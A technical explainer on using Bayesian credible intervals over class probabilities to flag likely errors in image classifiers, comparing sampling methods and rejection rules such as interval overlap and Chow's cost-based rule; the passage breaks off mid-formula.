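# Using credible intervals on class probabilities to flag likely errors in high-stakes image recognition

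## Image classifiers, posterior distributions and credible intervals

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph of skin "melanoma" or "naevus" (an ordinary mole), or a frame from a car's camera "pedestrian" or "cyclist". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images. For a new image, the network returns a number between 0 and 1 for each class, called the class probability, and the class with the highest probability is the answer.

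Some of an image classifier's answers will be wrong, and in medicine or driving it is useful to know which ones to check. A Bayesian classifier can help identify them by using many plausible settings of the weights instead of one. Each setting gives its own class probability for the image, so the result is a range of values. A range that contains a stated share of these values, such as 95%, is a credible interval. If the interval for the chosen class overlaps that of another class or crosses a decision threshold, the operator can flag the image and hold back the answer for human review or an automatic fallback. Most direct tests of this method date from 2019 and 2020 and used networks that are small by today's standards. The definition of the interval has not changed since then, but the methods for obtaining plausible weights have, as has the computation they require.

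### From scores to class probabilities

The last layer of a classification network produces one score per class, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the scores z into class probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 become class probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Doubling the scores to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the ranking alone but lifts the top probability to 0.980.

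Training tends to inflate these scores. The usual training objective penalises the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and this penalty keeps shrinking as the scores grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. The inflated scores carry over to new images, including those the network gets wrong. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that modern high-accuracy networks are systematically overconfident, with top probabilities higher than their share of correct answers, though vision transformers (a newer design) do better than the older convolutional networks.

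*Advancing Image Classification with Discrete Diffusion Classification Modeling* (2025) shows ten randomly chosen pictures that a standard 50-layer network, ResNet-50, misclassified. One shows a spider web in front of a car mirror. The correct label is "spider web", but the network gave "car mirror" a probability of nearly 100%. In most of the ten, the wrong class received too high a probability. Because the sample contains only errors, it cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are among all answers, but good average accuracy does not rule them out. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified almost 93% of the 10,000 test images correctly and got 708 wrong.

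A softmax probability is calculated from one particular setting of the network's weights. Training again from a different random start would produce different weights with much the same accuracy, and on a difficult image they might give a very different probability. *Measuring the Uncertainty of Predictions in Deep Neural Networks with Variational Inference* (Steinbrener, Posch and Pilz, 2020) shows this with a handwritten digit, which a network classified 100 times using slightly different plausible weights each time. The averaged answer was wrong, and some runs gave very high probabilities to other wrong digits. An operator who had only the weights from one of those runs would have seen a high class probability and no warning.

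### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive probability

Bayesian statistics treats the weights w as uncertain and describes them with a probability distribution. Before training, the prior distribution p(w) states which weights are plausible; a common choice is a bell curve around zero for each weight. The training data D then change it by Bayes' theorem into the posterior distribution:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

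For a classifier, p(D | w) is the product, over all training images, of the class probability that a network with weights w assigns to the correct label. Weights that fit the labels well therefore become more plausible. The denominator is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Nobody can compute it for any but the simplest networks, so all practical methods use an approximate posterior distribution.

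For a new image x, the posterior predictive probability of class k is the class probability averaged over the posterior distribution:

p(k | x, D) = ∫ p(k | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ p(k | x, wᵢ)

To calculate the right-hand side, a computer draws N settings w₁ to w_N from the (approximate) posterior distribution, runs the image through each of the N sampled networks, and takes the mean of their outputs. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest mean.

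Averaging mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from an ambiguous image or label, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model. More training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty. In a Bayesian neural network, the class probabilities for given weights express the aleatoric part and the distribution over the weights expresses the epistemic part, as Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*. An ordinary network has no distribution over its weights, so it provides only the class probabilities.

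A credible interval measures how much a class probability varies across the sampled networks, which the mean alone does not show. For example, if a scrawled digit could be a 4 or a 9, every sampled network might give "4" a probability close to 0.5. The interval is then narrow, because the plausible weights agree that the digit is ambiguous. If half the networks instead give 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the posterior predictive probability is still 0.5, but the interval is wide because the training data do not determine how to classify such a shape. The width of the interval therefore reflects epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty affects where the interval lies and need not make it wide.

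In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model and the features it receives. The photograph of the spider web and the car mirror, for example, is ambiguous only because each picture must be labelled with one object.

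### What the interval describes

People usually encounter intervals around numerical predictions, such as a temperature or a blood pressure. A class label is not a number, so no range runs from "melanoma" to "naevus". The predictive distribution of a label consists only of one probability per class, but each of those probabilities can have an interval. In an earlier account of the digit experiments, *Variational Inference to Measure Model Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Posch, Steinbrener and Pilz (2019) explain that with fixed weights the network's output for a class is a fixed number, so uncertainty about the weights implies uncertainty about that number. A 95% credible interval from 0.38 to 0.95 for "melanoma" means that 95% of the posterior distribution of this class probability lies between those values, not that "melanoma" has a 95% probability of being correct.

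A confidence interval looks like a credible interval on the page but means something different. It comes from frequentist statistics, which treats the unknown quantity as fixed and the interval as random. If researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value, but this doesn't give the probability that any particular interval contains it. A credible interval does give that probability, provided one accepts the model and the prior. In *bayesics*, a description of a statistics package, Sewell and Arakkal (2026) call credible intervals "precisely what practitioners wish confidence intervals were".

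Both kinds of interval can appear in the same classifier. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) puts a confidence-type interval around the posterior predictive probability to bound the error from averaging a limited number of draws. That interval narrows towards a single value as the number of draws grows, whereas a credible interval settles at a stable width because the posterior distribution itself has a spread. Credible intervals also differ from the sets of candidate labels, such as "melanoma or naevus", that conformal prediction produces.

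### Computing the interval

Given a way to draw weights, the procedure is short:

1. Draw N settings of the weights from the approximate posterior distribution, which gives N sampled networks.
2. Run the image through each of them and record the class probabilities.
3. For each class, average the N values. The class with the highest average is the answer.
4. For each class separately, sort the N values from smallest to largest.
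5. For a credible level of 95%, take the 2.5% quantile, the value with 2.5% of the draws below it, as the lower end and the 97.5% quantile as the upper end. For a level of 99%, take the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles.

Suppose that 100 sampled networks classify a photograph of a skin lesion as melanoma, naevus or keratosis (a harmless growth). The results below are invented.

| Class | Mean | Three smallest values | Three largest values | 95% interval |
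|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.72 | 0.31, 0.36, 0.40 | 0.94, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.38 to 0.95 |
| Naevus | 0.24 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.54, 0.58, 0.63 | 0.04 to 0.56 |
| Keratosis | 0.04 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08, 0.10, 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.09 |

Since 2.5% of 100 draws is two and a half, the lower end of melanoma's interval lies between the second and third smallest values, here at their midpoint of 0.38. The upper end lies between the second and third largest. The classifier predicts melanoma with a posterior predictive probability of 0.72, and its interval overlaps the one for naevus between 0.38 and 0.56.

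Even this simple rule has alternatives. The standard quantile functions in Python's NumPy library and in R count positions differently from this rule by default, and place the 2.5% quantile of 100 values between the third and fourth smallest. If the fourth smallest melanoma value were 0.43, the lower end would move from 0.38 to 0.41, which could decide a close case. Another option is to use the shortest interval that holds 95% of the draws instead of cutting 2.5% from each side. The two intervals differ when the values of a class probability cluster near 1, because the equal-sided interval leaves out the very highest values and the shortest one tends to keep them. Anyone reporting results from such a screen should state the rule along with the credible level.

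### Where the sampled networks come from

Variational inference replaces the posterior distribution, which nobody can compute, with a simpler distribution q(w) that a computer can sample from, and adjusts q until it resembles the posterior as closely as its form allows. The measure of resemblance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one distribution departs from another. Minimising it directly would require the unknown posterior, but the same q also minimises a quantity that a computer can estimate:

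−E_q[ln p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The left term is the ordinary training objective, averaged over weights drawn from q, and the right term penalises departures from the prior. Training is therefore much like ordinary training, except that each step draws new weights.

The most common form of q gives each weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation, which doubles the number of values to train. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested this on a text classifier with 9.9 million weights. The Bayesian version had 19.8 million parameters and took 23 minutes to train, compared with 65 minutes for five ordinary networks. It was less accurate than a single ordinary network, with 75% of answers correct compared with 81%.

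At the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, Steinbrener and colleagues cut the number of extra parameters to almost nothing. In their version a random weight in layer i has the form

w = m (1 + τᵢ ε)

where m is the weight's mean, ε is a fresh random number from the standard bell curve, and τᵢ is a single value that all the weights in the layer share. The biases, which are constants added to each unit's input, have a τ of their own, so each layer needs two variance parameters. LeNet, the small digit-reading network in their main test, has more than 430,000 parameters, and the method added eight. The fitted values are easy to read. In one layer of LeNet τ came out at 0.76, which means that roughly 9% of its weights change sign in any given draw; in another it was below 0.0001, and those weights hardly moved. The price of so few parameters is rigidity, since no weight can be more uncertain,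 relative to its size, than its neighbours in the layer. Posch and colleagues defended the trade by arguing that the richer form often fails to converge in deep networks, so that its theoretical advantage goes unrealised. Computing time did not shrink along with the parameter count. The Klagenfurt group estimated about six times as many arithmetic operations per pass as in an ordinary network, mostly for drawing random weights, and it used 100 passes per image.

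Convergence is now somewhat less of a worry. Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, gave every weight its own variance in a ResNet-101 with 43 million weights and in a vision transformer with 305 million. A training step on the ResNet took 0.13 seconds for the ordinary network, 0.25 for standard variational inference and 0.33 for Kim's variant. Memory use was 0.30, 0.96 and 0.33 gigabytes, respectively. On photographs of pets, neither variational version made more errors than the ordinary network. Kim used publicly available trained weights as the starting point and as the prior means, which may explain why accuracy did not fall here as it did in the text classifier trained from scratch.

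Dropout is easier to set up. Many networks already use it in training, where the program switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not depend on any of them. This normally stops when training ends. If it continues, each pass uses a different random selection and so acts as a sampled network. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) treats this method as a good baseline because it is simple and works almost everywhere. It adds no parameters and needs no special training, but each draw takes one pass. However, the approximate posterior distribution is crude, since each weight is either at its trained value or at zero.

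An ensemble consists of several ordinary networks trained separately from different random starts. Strictly speaking, its members are not draws from a posterior distribution, and *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* notes that ensembles lack a fully Bayesian interpretation. The members still often perform better than draws from the other methods. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this to the members reaching quite different solutions, whereas most approximations explore the area around a single solution. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of members, so ensembles stay small. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* used five or ten members.

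The Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of a trained network, wide in directions where the training objective is flat and narrow where it curves sharply. As *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) points out, this avoids retraining, but the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes the curvature, is difficult to handle. For the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, the full table would have more than 100 trillion entries, so practitioners keep only its diagonal, break it into small blocks, or restrict it to the last layer.

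Current practice on large networks has been moving towards giving random weights only to the last layer, so that an image passes just once through the fixed earlier layers, the trunk. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a treatment of all layers. They linearised both versions, replacing the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights. In their theoretical analysis, the last-layer version was at a disadvantage only when the number of data points far exceeded the network's width, and in their experiments that gap disappeared after training. Across regression, image classification and language tasks, the last-layer version matched the full treatment with much less computation. It also often came close to ensembles, which Wilson and colleagues describe as the gold standard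 in performance but prohibitively demanding to compute.

Thompson and colleagues argue that the simplest last-layer methods are too limited, because a linear final layer can express uncertainty only around class boundaries that are straight lines in terms of the trunk's features. They propose a richer Bayesian layer instead. Their clearest demonstration of what goes wrong when data are sparse is a one-dimensional curve-fitting problem, and it covers approximations other than the linear last layer. The broader comparison by Wilson and colleagues is stronger evidence about image classifiers.

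### How many draws the tails need

A mean makes use of every draw. The end of a 95% interval depends on the few draws at the edge, and is correspondingly less stable. Sewell and Arakkal give the formula for independent draws. The standard error of an estimated quantile, its typical deviation from the true value, is approximately

√(q(1 − q) / N) / g

where q is the quantile (0.025 for the lower end of a 95% interval), N is the number of draws and g is the height of the posterior density at that point. In the tails g is small, so the error is large. For a bell-shaped posterior with a standard deviation of 0.10, a hundred draws fix the mean to within about 0.010 and the 2.5% quantile to within about 0.027. Equal precision at the interval's end takes about seven times as many draws, and at the end of a 99% interval about 24 times as many.

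The posterior distribution of a class probability is seldom bell-shaped. When most of the values are close to 1, the lower end of the interval lies in a long, thin tail where the density g is even smaller. For the predicted class, this lower end determines whether the interval overlaps another class's. Sewell and Arakkal show that, in extreme cases, estimating an interval's end can require several orders of magnitude more draws than estimating the mean.

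Of 100 draws, on average 2.5 fall below the true 2.5% quantile, the lower end of a 95% interval, but in about 8% of runs none do, and in about 11% five or more do. A 99% interval from 200 draws is less reliable. On average, only one draw falls below the true 0.5% quantile, its lower end, and in 37% of runs none do. The screen can therefore flag a borderline image in one run and not in the next. Steinbrener and colleagues observed this kind of variation in their own results with 100 passes.

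Some researchers draw the weights once and reuse them for every image. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), for example, describes a fixed bank of 100 weight draws for each Bayesian network. An image then receives the same interval every time, which is useful for auditing. Sampling error remains, however, and an unlucky bank distorts the intervals of all images in the same run. Repeating the calculation with that bank will never reveal the problem.

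Small ensembles have far too few members to estimate a 95% credible interval. Even if five members were true draws from the posterior distribution, the range from their smallest to their largest value would contain only two thirds of the posterior probability on average. It takes 39 draws for that average to reach 95%. Software will still return a "2.5% quantile" of five values, but it does so by interpolating between the two smallest, which makes the interval even narrower than the range. Common research settings are little better. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses three ensemble members, 20 dropout passes and 20 Laplace draws for its baselines. These numbers can be enough to estimate an average, but 20 draws are too few to estimate a 2.5% quantile, because on average only half a draw falls below it.

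The number of draws needed also depends on how the operator uses them. *Beyond Car Sharing* (2026) reports how often 95% intervals from a Bayesian network forecasting for 45 base stations contained the actual outcome. In the most volatile group, that share varied by 14.3 percentage points between stations and repetitions with 25 draws, and by 1.9 points with 1,000. Decisions based on the forecasts were already stable at 100 draws. However, the task was not image classification, and a screen that flags images by comparing interval endpoints depends directly on values that are unstable when there are few draws.

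Denoodt and Hess timed a ResNet-18 with random weights in all layers on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. It needed 0.125 seconds per image for 30 draws and 0.813 seconds for 200. At that rate 1,000 draws would take about four seconds, which is tolerable for a biopsy slide but too slow for a moving car. They reduced the time by stopping as soon as the leading class was clear, after 49 draws on average, although a quarter of the images needed 183 or more. An interval screen would need a stricter stopping rule, because locating the ends of the leading class's interval is harder than identifying the class. Making only the last layer Bayesian reduces the computation further. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, like the one Gogulapati trained, that layer holds 5,130 of the 11 million weights. After one pass through the earlier layers, a thousand draws of the last layer take about five million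 multiplications, a small fraction of the work in that pass.

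## Rules that turn an interval into a flag

Once each class has an interval, the operator needs a rule for deciding which images to flag. Some reasonable-looking rules accept images even when the classifier assigns the predicted class a probability only slightly above 0.5. In the formulas below, a is the predicted class and m is its posterior predictive probability. Lₖ and Uₖ are the lower and upper ends of the interval for class k, and pᵢₖ is the probability that sampled network i assigns to class k.

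### Five rules

| Rule | Flag the image when | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Lₐ is at or below the largest Uₖ of the other classes | Credible level |
| Threshold crossing (two classes) | L ≤ τ ≤ U | Credible level, threshold τ |
| Width | Uₐ − Lₐ exceeds a cutoff | Credible level, cutoff |
| Difference | The interval of pᵢₐ − pᵢᵦ contains 0, where b is the class with the second-highest mean | Credible level |
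| Vote share | Too few sampled networks have a as their top class | Minimum share |

Posch and Pilz (2019), two members of the Klagenfurt group, give the plainest form of the overlap rule in *Correlated Parameters to Accurately Measure Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*. They call an answer "quite certain" if the interval of the predicted class does not overlap the interval of any other class, and uncertain if it does. The rule flags the photograph in the invented skin-lesion example because the intervals for melanoma and naevus overlap. The rule's only setting is the credible level. A 99% interval contains the 95% interval from the same draws, so raising the level can only add flags, on correct answers as well as wrong ones. Posch and Pilz recommend a level close to 100% for self-driving cars.

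Threshold crossing flags a prediction when its interval contains the probability at which the action changes. For example, a clinic might refer every patient whose melanoma probability exceeds 0.10. An interval from 0.04 to 0.30 would then be flagged because it doesn't settle whether to refer the patient, even though melanoma is the less likely class throughout the interval. Hirnschall (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Bayesian GANs with Log-Signatures for Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection*, applies the same rule to payments, defining a prediction as uncertain if the classification threshold lies inside the 90% interval.

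Hirnschall's evaluation used the width of the interval as a score. Given one misclassified and one correctly classified transaction, the misclassified one had the wider interval 87% to 93% of the time, depending on how much labelled data the model had. Part of this success comes from the width repeating information already in the mean. If a class probability averages m, its standard deviation cannot exceed √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.50 when m is 0.5 but only 0.10 when m is 0.99. Barely 1% of the simulated transactions were fraudulent, so most fraud probabilities probably lay close to 0, where there is little room for a wide interval. The width also doesn't show where the interval lies. An interval from 0.80 to 0.99 is wider than one from 0.45 to 0.55, even though every value in the first strongly favours the predicted class.

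The difference and vote-share rules need the individual draws, not just the ends of the intervals. For the difference rule, the computer subtracts the runner-up's probability from the leader's within each sampled network, sorts the N differences and takes their quantiles. For the vote share, it counts the networks whose top class is class a, so a network that gives melanoma a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one that gives it 0.99.

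### With two classes, most of the rules coincide

When there are only two classes, the overlap rule is the same as asking whether the interval contains 0.5. The two probabilities from any sampled network add up to 1, so sorting the values for class 1 from smallest to largest sorts those for class 2 from largest to smallest. If the interval for class 1 runs from L to U, the interval for class 2 runs from 1 − U to 1 − L. Two intervals overlap when each one starts no later than the other ends:

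L ≤ 1 − L and 1 − U ≤ U

The left-hand condition is equivalent to L ≤ 0.5 and the right-hand one to U ≥ 0.5. Both hold exactly when the interval contains 0.5.

The difference rule gives the same result. The difference between the two classes is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so its interval runs from 2L − 1 to 2U − 1, which contains 0 exactly when L ≤ 0.5 ≤ U. A vote-share rule with a minimum of 97.5% gives nearly the same result, since a 95% interval lies above 0.5 when about 97.5% of the draws do. With 100 draws and the counting rule from the skin-lesion example, three draws on the other side of 0.5 always trigger a flag, one never does, and two may, depending on how close the neighbouring values are to 0.5.

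Corani and Mignatti (2014), in *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, proved a counterpart of this result for a different kind of interval. They averaged many simple statistical models and varied the prior over those models, which gave each class a lowest and a highest probability. They then compared two criteria for preferring one class to another. Interval-dominance requires the preferred class's interval to lie wholly above the other's, while maximality requires the preferred class to be more probable under every prior in the range. The criteria are equivalent when there are two classes, but interval-dominance is generally more cautious when there are more.

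### With more classes, overlap and difference can disagree

Take a classifier with five classes whose sampled networks lie evenly along a line between two extremes:

| | Top class | Second class | Three other classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Other extreme | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

The 95% interval of the top class runs from about 0.385 to 0.585, and that of the second class from about 0.205 to 0.405. The intervals overlap, so the overlap rule flags the image, even though the top class leads by 0.18 in every draw. The sampled networks differ only in how much probability they assign to the three minor classes, and when that share shrinks, both leading classes gain. The difference rule therefore accepts the image, and the vote share is 100%.

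The overlap rule goes wrong here because separate intervals don't record which values came from the same network. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) uses the remaining information, the lowest and highest sampled probability of each class, to form a credal set, which contains every distribution within those limits. In the example, this set includes a distribution with 0.38 for the top class, 0.41 for the second and 0.21 for the rest. No sampled network produced anything like it, but the overlap rule treats it as possible.

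A stricter comparison uses only the distributions that the models give. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) defines one class as dominating another if it is more probable under every distribution in the set. The difference rule requires this only for a stated share of the draws, so it is better suited than the overlap rule to detecting disagreement about which of two classes is more probable.

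The difference rule has its own weakness, however, because it compares only the two classes with the highest means. Suppose that 90% of the sampled networks give three classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and the other 10% give 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70. The means are 0.56, 0.37 and 0.07. The first class beats the second in every network, so the difference rule accepts the image, even though one network in ten puts the third class well ahead. The overlap rule flags the image, as does a minimum vote share of 97.5%. Comparing the first class with every other class, instead of only the second, fixes the difference rule.

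### Three hard cases

All these rules except the width cutoff test whether the plausible networks agree on a ranking or on which side of a threshold an image falls. An operator usually wants to know how likely the answer is to be wrong, and agreement among the networks can be a poor guide to that.

Suppose the interval for the predicted class in a two-class problem runs from 0.55 to 0.57. The overlap rule accepts the prediction because the interval excludes 0.5, and the difference rule accepts it too. The vote share is at or near 100%, and the interval is very narrow. But the posterior predictive probability is about 0.56, so under the model the prediction has about a 44% chance of being wrong, and this uncertainty is aleatoric.

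Now suppose the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.999 with a mean of 0.93. Most sampled networks give the class a probability near 1, and a few give the other class a higher probability. The interval contains 0.5 and is very wide, so the overlap, difference and width rules all flag the image. The mean implies a 7% chance of error.

The problem grows with the number of classes. If there are three classes, the leading one might have an interval from 0.40 to 0.46, the second an interval from 0.28 to 0.36, and the third the remaining probability of about 0.25. The overlap rule accepts the leading class because neither of the others reaches its interval, although its mean probability of about 0.43 makes it more likely wrong than right. An accepted answer has an implied error chance below 50% when there are two classes, but with ten, the leader could pass with a probability only slightly above 0.1 if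 all the intervals are narrow enough.

As training data accumulate, the intervals shrink and the overlap rule flags fewer images. Corani and Mignatti found this with their own method, which withheld judgement less often as the training set grew. But the aleatoric uncertainty remains, so the rule would eventually flag only near-ties and accept nearly all the errors that come from ambiguity.

### Chow's rule

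A rule based on costs sorts these cases differently. More than half a century ago, Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal way for a recognition system to reject some of its inputs. The derivation takes only a few lines. Let a missed error cost C and a review cost R, and assume that the reviewer always finds the right answer. Accepting the classifier's answer costs C if it is wrong and nothing if it is right, so the expected cost is C(1 − m). A review always costs R. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

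C(1 − m) > R, or 1 − m > R/C

If a review costs R and a missed error costs C, the operator should flag every image with an implied error chance above R/C. This limit is 1% when a missed error costs 100 times as much as a review, and 10% when it costs ten times as much. If the reviewer errs with probability e, the expected cost of a review rises to R + eC and the limit rises to R/C + e.

The formula contains only the mean because the expected cost of accepting the answer under sampled network i, C(1 − pᵢₐ), is linear in pᵢₐ. Averaging over all the networks therefore gives C(1 − m), whatever the spread. If every sampled network gives the predicted class 0.90, the chance of an error is 10%. If half give it 0.99 and the other half 0.81, the chance is also 10%, so accepting the answer has the same expected cost.

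With a review costing a tenth of a missed error, Chow's rule reverses all three decisions of the overlap rule:

| Interval of the predicted class | Implied error chance | Overlap rule | Chow's rule, R/C = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.57, two classes | 44% | Accept | Flag |
| 0.45 to 0.999, two classes | 7% | Flag | Accept |
| 0.40 to 0.46, three classes | 57% | Accept | Flag |

The same reasoning gives different limits when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed melanoma carries a loss of 100, an unnecessary referral 10 and a review 2. If p is the mean probability of melanoma, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 100p and referring the patient has an expected loss of 10(1 − p). Review has the lowest expected loss when both exceed 2, which is when p lies between 0.02 and 0.80. The rule again depends only on the mean, so it sends patients in this wide range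 to review whether or not the sampled networks agree.

### Arguments for using the spread

Chow's rule is optimal if m is the true chance that the answer is right, but in practice m is an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the class probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. These thresholds do not use the spread. The spread is useful if the errors in m are concentrated where the sampled networks disagree. In that case, an average of 0.93 is less reliable when the individual values range from 0.45 to 0.999.

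Corani and Mignatti offer some evidence of this. They predicted whether marmot burrows were present in 10-metre squares of an Alpine valley and separated the squares where the more probable answer depended on the prior. In one version of the method, these made up 2% to 8% of the total. The averaged model was right on about 60% of them and more than 90% of the rest. This contrast overstates the case for intervals, though. Burrows occupied fewer than 5% of the squares, so a model that always predicted "absent" would have been right on more than 95% of them. The interval for each doubtful square also contained 0.5 by definition, and many of the averages may have been close to 0.5, where 60% accuracy is unsurprising. However, Corani and Mignatti report from earlier work that the averaged probability alone hardly identifies such cases.

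Comparing images with the same mean m but different spreads shows whether the spread adds information about errors. It does if the images with wider intervals are wrong more often. Otherwise, adding the spread counts the same disagreement twice, since averaging already lowers the top probability when the networks favour different classes. For example, when the networks split evenly between 0.95 and 0.05, the mean is 0.5, so Chow's rule already flags the image at any review cost below half the cost of an error.

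Another argument concerns caution. Some decision makers do not want to rely on an average and prefer protection against the worst plausible value. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several criteria for choosing an action when the probabilities are known only as a set. One of them, Γ-maximin, selects the action whose worst-case expected result is best. Applied to the cost problem above, with the lower end Lₐ as the worst plausible probability, it flags the image when

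1 − Lₐ > R/C

*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* builds a guarantee of this kind into the classifier. The classifier returns the smallest set of labels whose total probability is at least a required level under every plausible distribution. A single label is enough only if its lowest plausible probability reaches that level. If the required level is 90%, the classifier returns both labels for the interval from 0.45 to 0.999.

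But worst-case protection does not lead to the overlap rule. With two classes, the overlap rule flags an image when Lₐ is 0.5 or less, which is nearly the same as the worst-case rule when a review costs half as much as a missed error. If reviews are cheaper than that, a cautious operator should flag many images that the overlap rule accepts. At R/C = 0.10, the worst-case rule flags all three hard cases, but it will also flag many correct answers, and it depends entirely on the unstable lower end of the interval.

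Corani and Mignatti defend caution with a story about two doctors. One diagnoses patients at random, and the other always answers "healthy or diseased". If naming both possibilities gets half credit, the two doctors have the same average score, but the second doctor's score never varies, so a risk-averse hospital manager should prefer that doctor. This is a good reason to value honest admissions of ignorance but a weaker reason to value narrow intervals, because the spread doesn't affect the risk for a single image. An answer with m = 0.90 is wrong one time in ten whether or not the sampled networks agree.

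The spread does affect the risk over many similar images. Suppose a hospital accepts 1,000 of them, all with m = 0.90. If every sampled network gives 0.90, the hospital can expect about 100 errors, rarely more than 20 above or below that. If half the networks give 0.99 and half give 0.81, it should expect either about 10 errors or about 190, depending on which networks are right. The average is still 100. But if 190 errors would be much more than twice as bad as 95, the hospital has a sound reason to review some of these images. Its total loss is then not proportional to the number of errors, so Chow's derivation no longer applies.

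### Regret and the value of more labels

A wide interval might also show where more labelled images would help. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, turn this thought into a rule. They measure the regret, which is the expected gap between the classifier's performance and that of an ideal predictor that knows the right model. When every error costs 1, the regret is

E = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ pᵢₖ − m

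The sum averages each sampled network's highest class probability, even if the networks favor different classes. The rule flags the image when E exceeds a chosen cost.

If every sampled network picks the same class, the two terms are equal and the regret is zero, however wide the interval. For example, class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same answer, so knowing the right weights would not change it. Like the vote share, the regret counts only disagreement about the top class, but it also weights that disagreement by how strongly the dissenting networks prefer another class. In the hard case with a mean of 0.93, suppose that 4% of the networks dissent and give the other class 0.6 on average. They then prefer it by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the regret is 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008. Knowing the right weights would therefore reduce the 7% error chance by less than one percentage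 point, yet the overlap rule flags the image.

In simulated curve-fitting problems, Franc and Paplham's rule gave the lowest regret among accepted inputs at every training set size, as expected, since the rule minimises regret. With small training sets, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well. Franc and Paplham leave applications to real data for future work.

Regret has done poorly as a guide to which images to label. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used image collections in which several people had labelled each picture. They treated the spread of those labels as the true class probabilities, which let them calculate a classifier's actual regret on each image and request labels where it was highest. On a suite of datasets that includes microscopy, plankton and tree species, the median result was slightly worse than random selection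 when the networks learned from the full spread of labels, and about 4% worse when they learned from one label per image. On photographs of faces, selecting by regret beat random selection by 3% and 7.5% respectively. Selecting by standard scores, such as the entropy of the prediction, generally worked better than regret on both the suite and the faces. The benefit of a label depends on how it changes the retrained classifier on all other images, which the regret on one image does not measure. Intervals from an approximate posterior distribution are unlikely to guide labelling better than the true regret.

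Even a good guide to labelling would have little effect on the current decision to flag. If the reviewer's answer goes back into the training set and is worth V to the operator, the net cost of a review falls from R to R − V. Chow's limit then becomes (R − V)/C, but the mean is still the quantity to compare with it.

Two of the arguments therefore hold. The spread is worth including in the rule if it predicts errors that the mean misses, which the operator can test, or if the operator has reason to fear many errors at once. Neither argument favours the overlap rule in particular.

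### Combining the mean and the spread

A simple combined rule adds a penalty for disagreement to the implied error chance. With s as the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability across the sampled networks, it flags the image when

1 − m + κs > R/C

Setting κ to 0 gives Chow's rule, and larger values bring the rule closer to the worst-case rule. A standard deviation of 0.13 would be plausible for the interval from 0.45 to 0.999. At R/C = 0.10, the rule accepts that image if κ is 0.2, since 0.07 + 0.026 = 0.096 is below 0.10, and flags it if κ is 0.5. It flags the other two hard cases at any κ. The operator can choose κ by calculating the total cost of missed errors and reviews on labelled images not used in training. If the total is lowest when κ is 0, including the standard deviation doesn't reduce the cost on that task. An operator who fears many errors at once may still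 prefer a larger κ.

Paplhám and colleagues derive a combined rule from an explicit goal: accept as many images as possible while keeping both the average loss and the average regret on accepted images below set limits. They split the implied error chance into an aleatoric part A and the regret E, so that A + E = 1 − m when every error costs 1. Under mild conditions, the optimal rule flags an image when

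(1 − λ)A + λE > t

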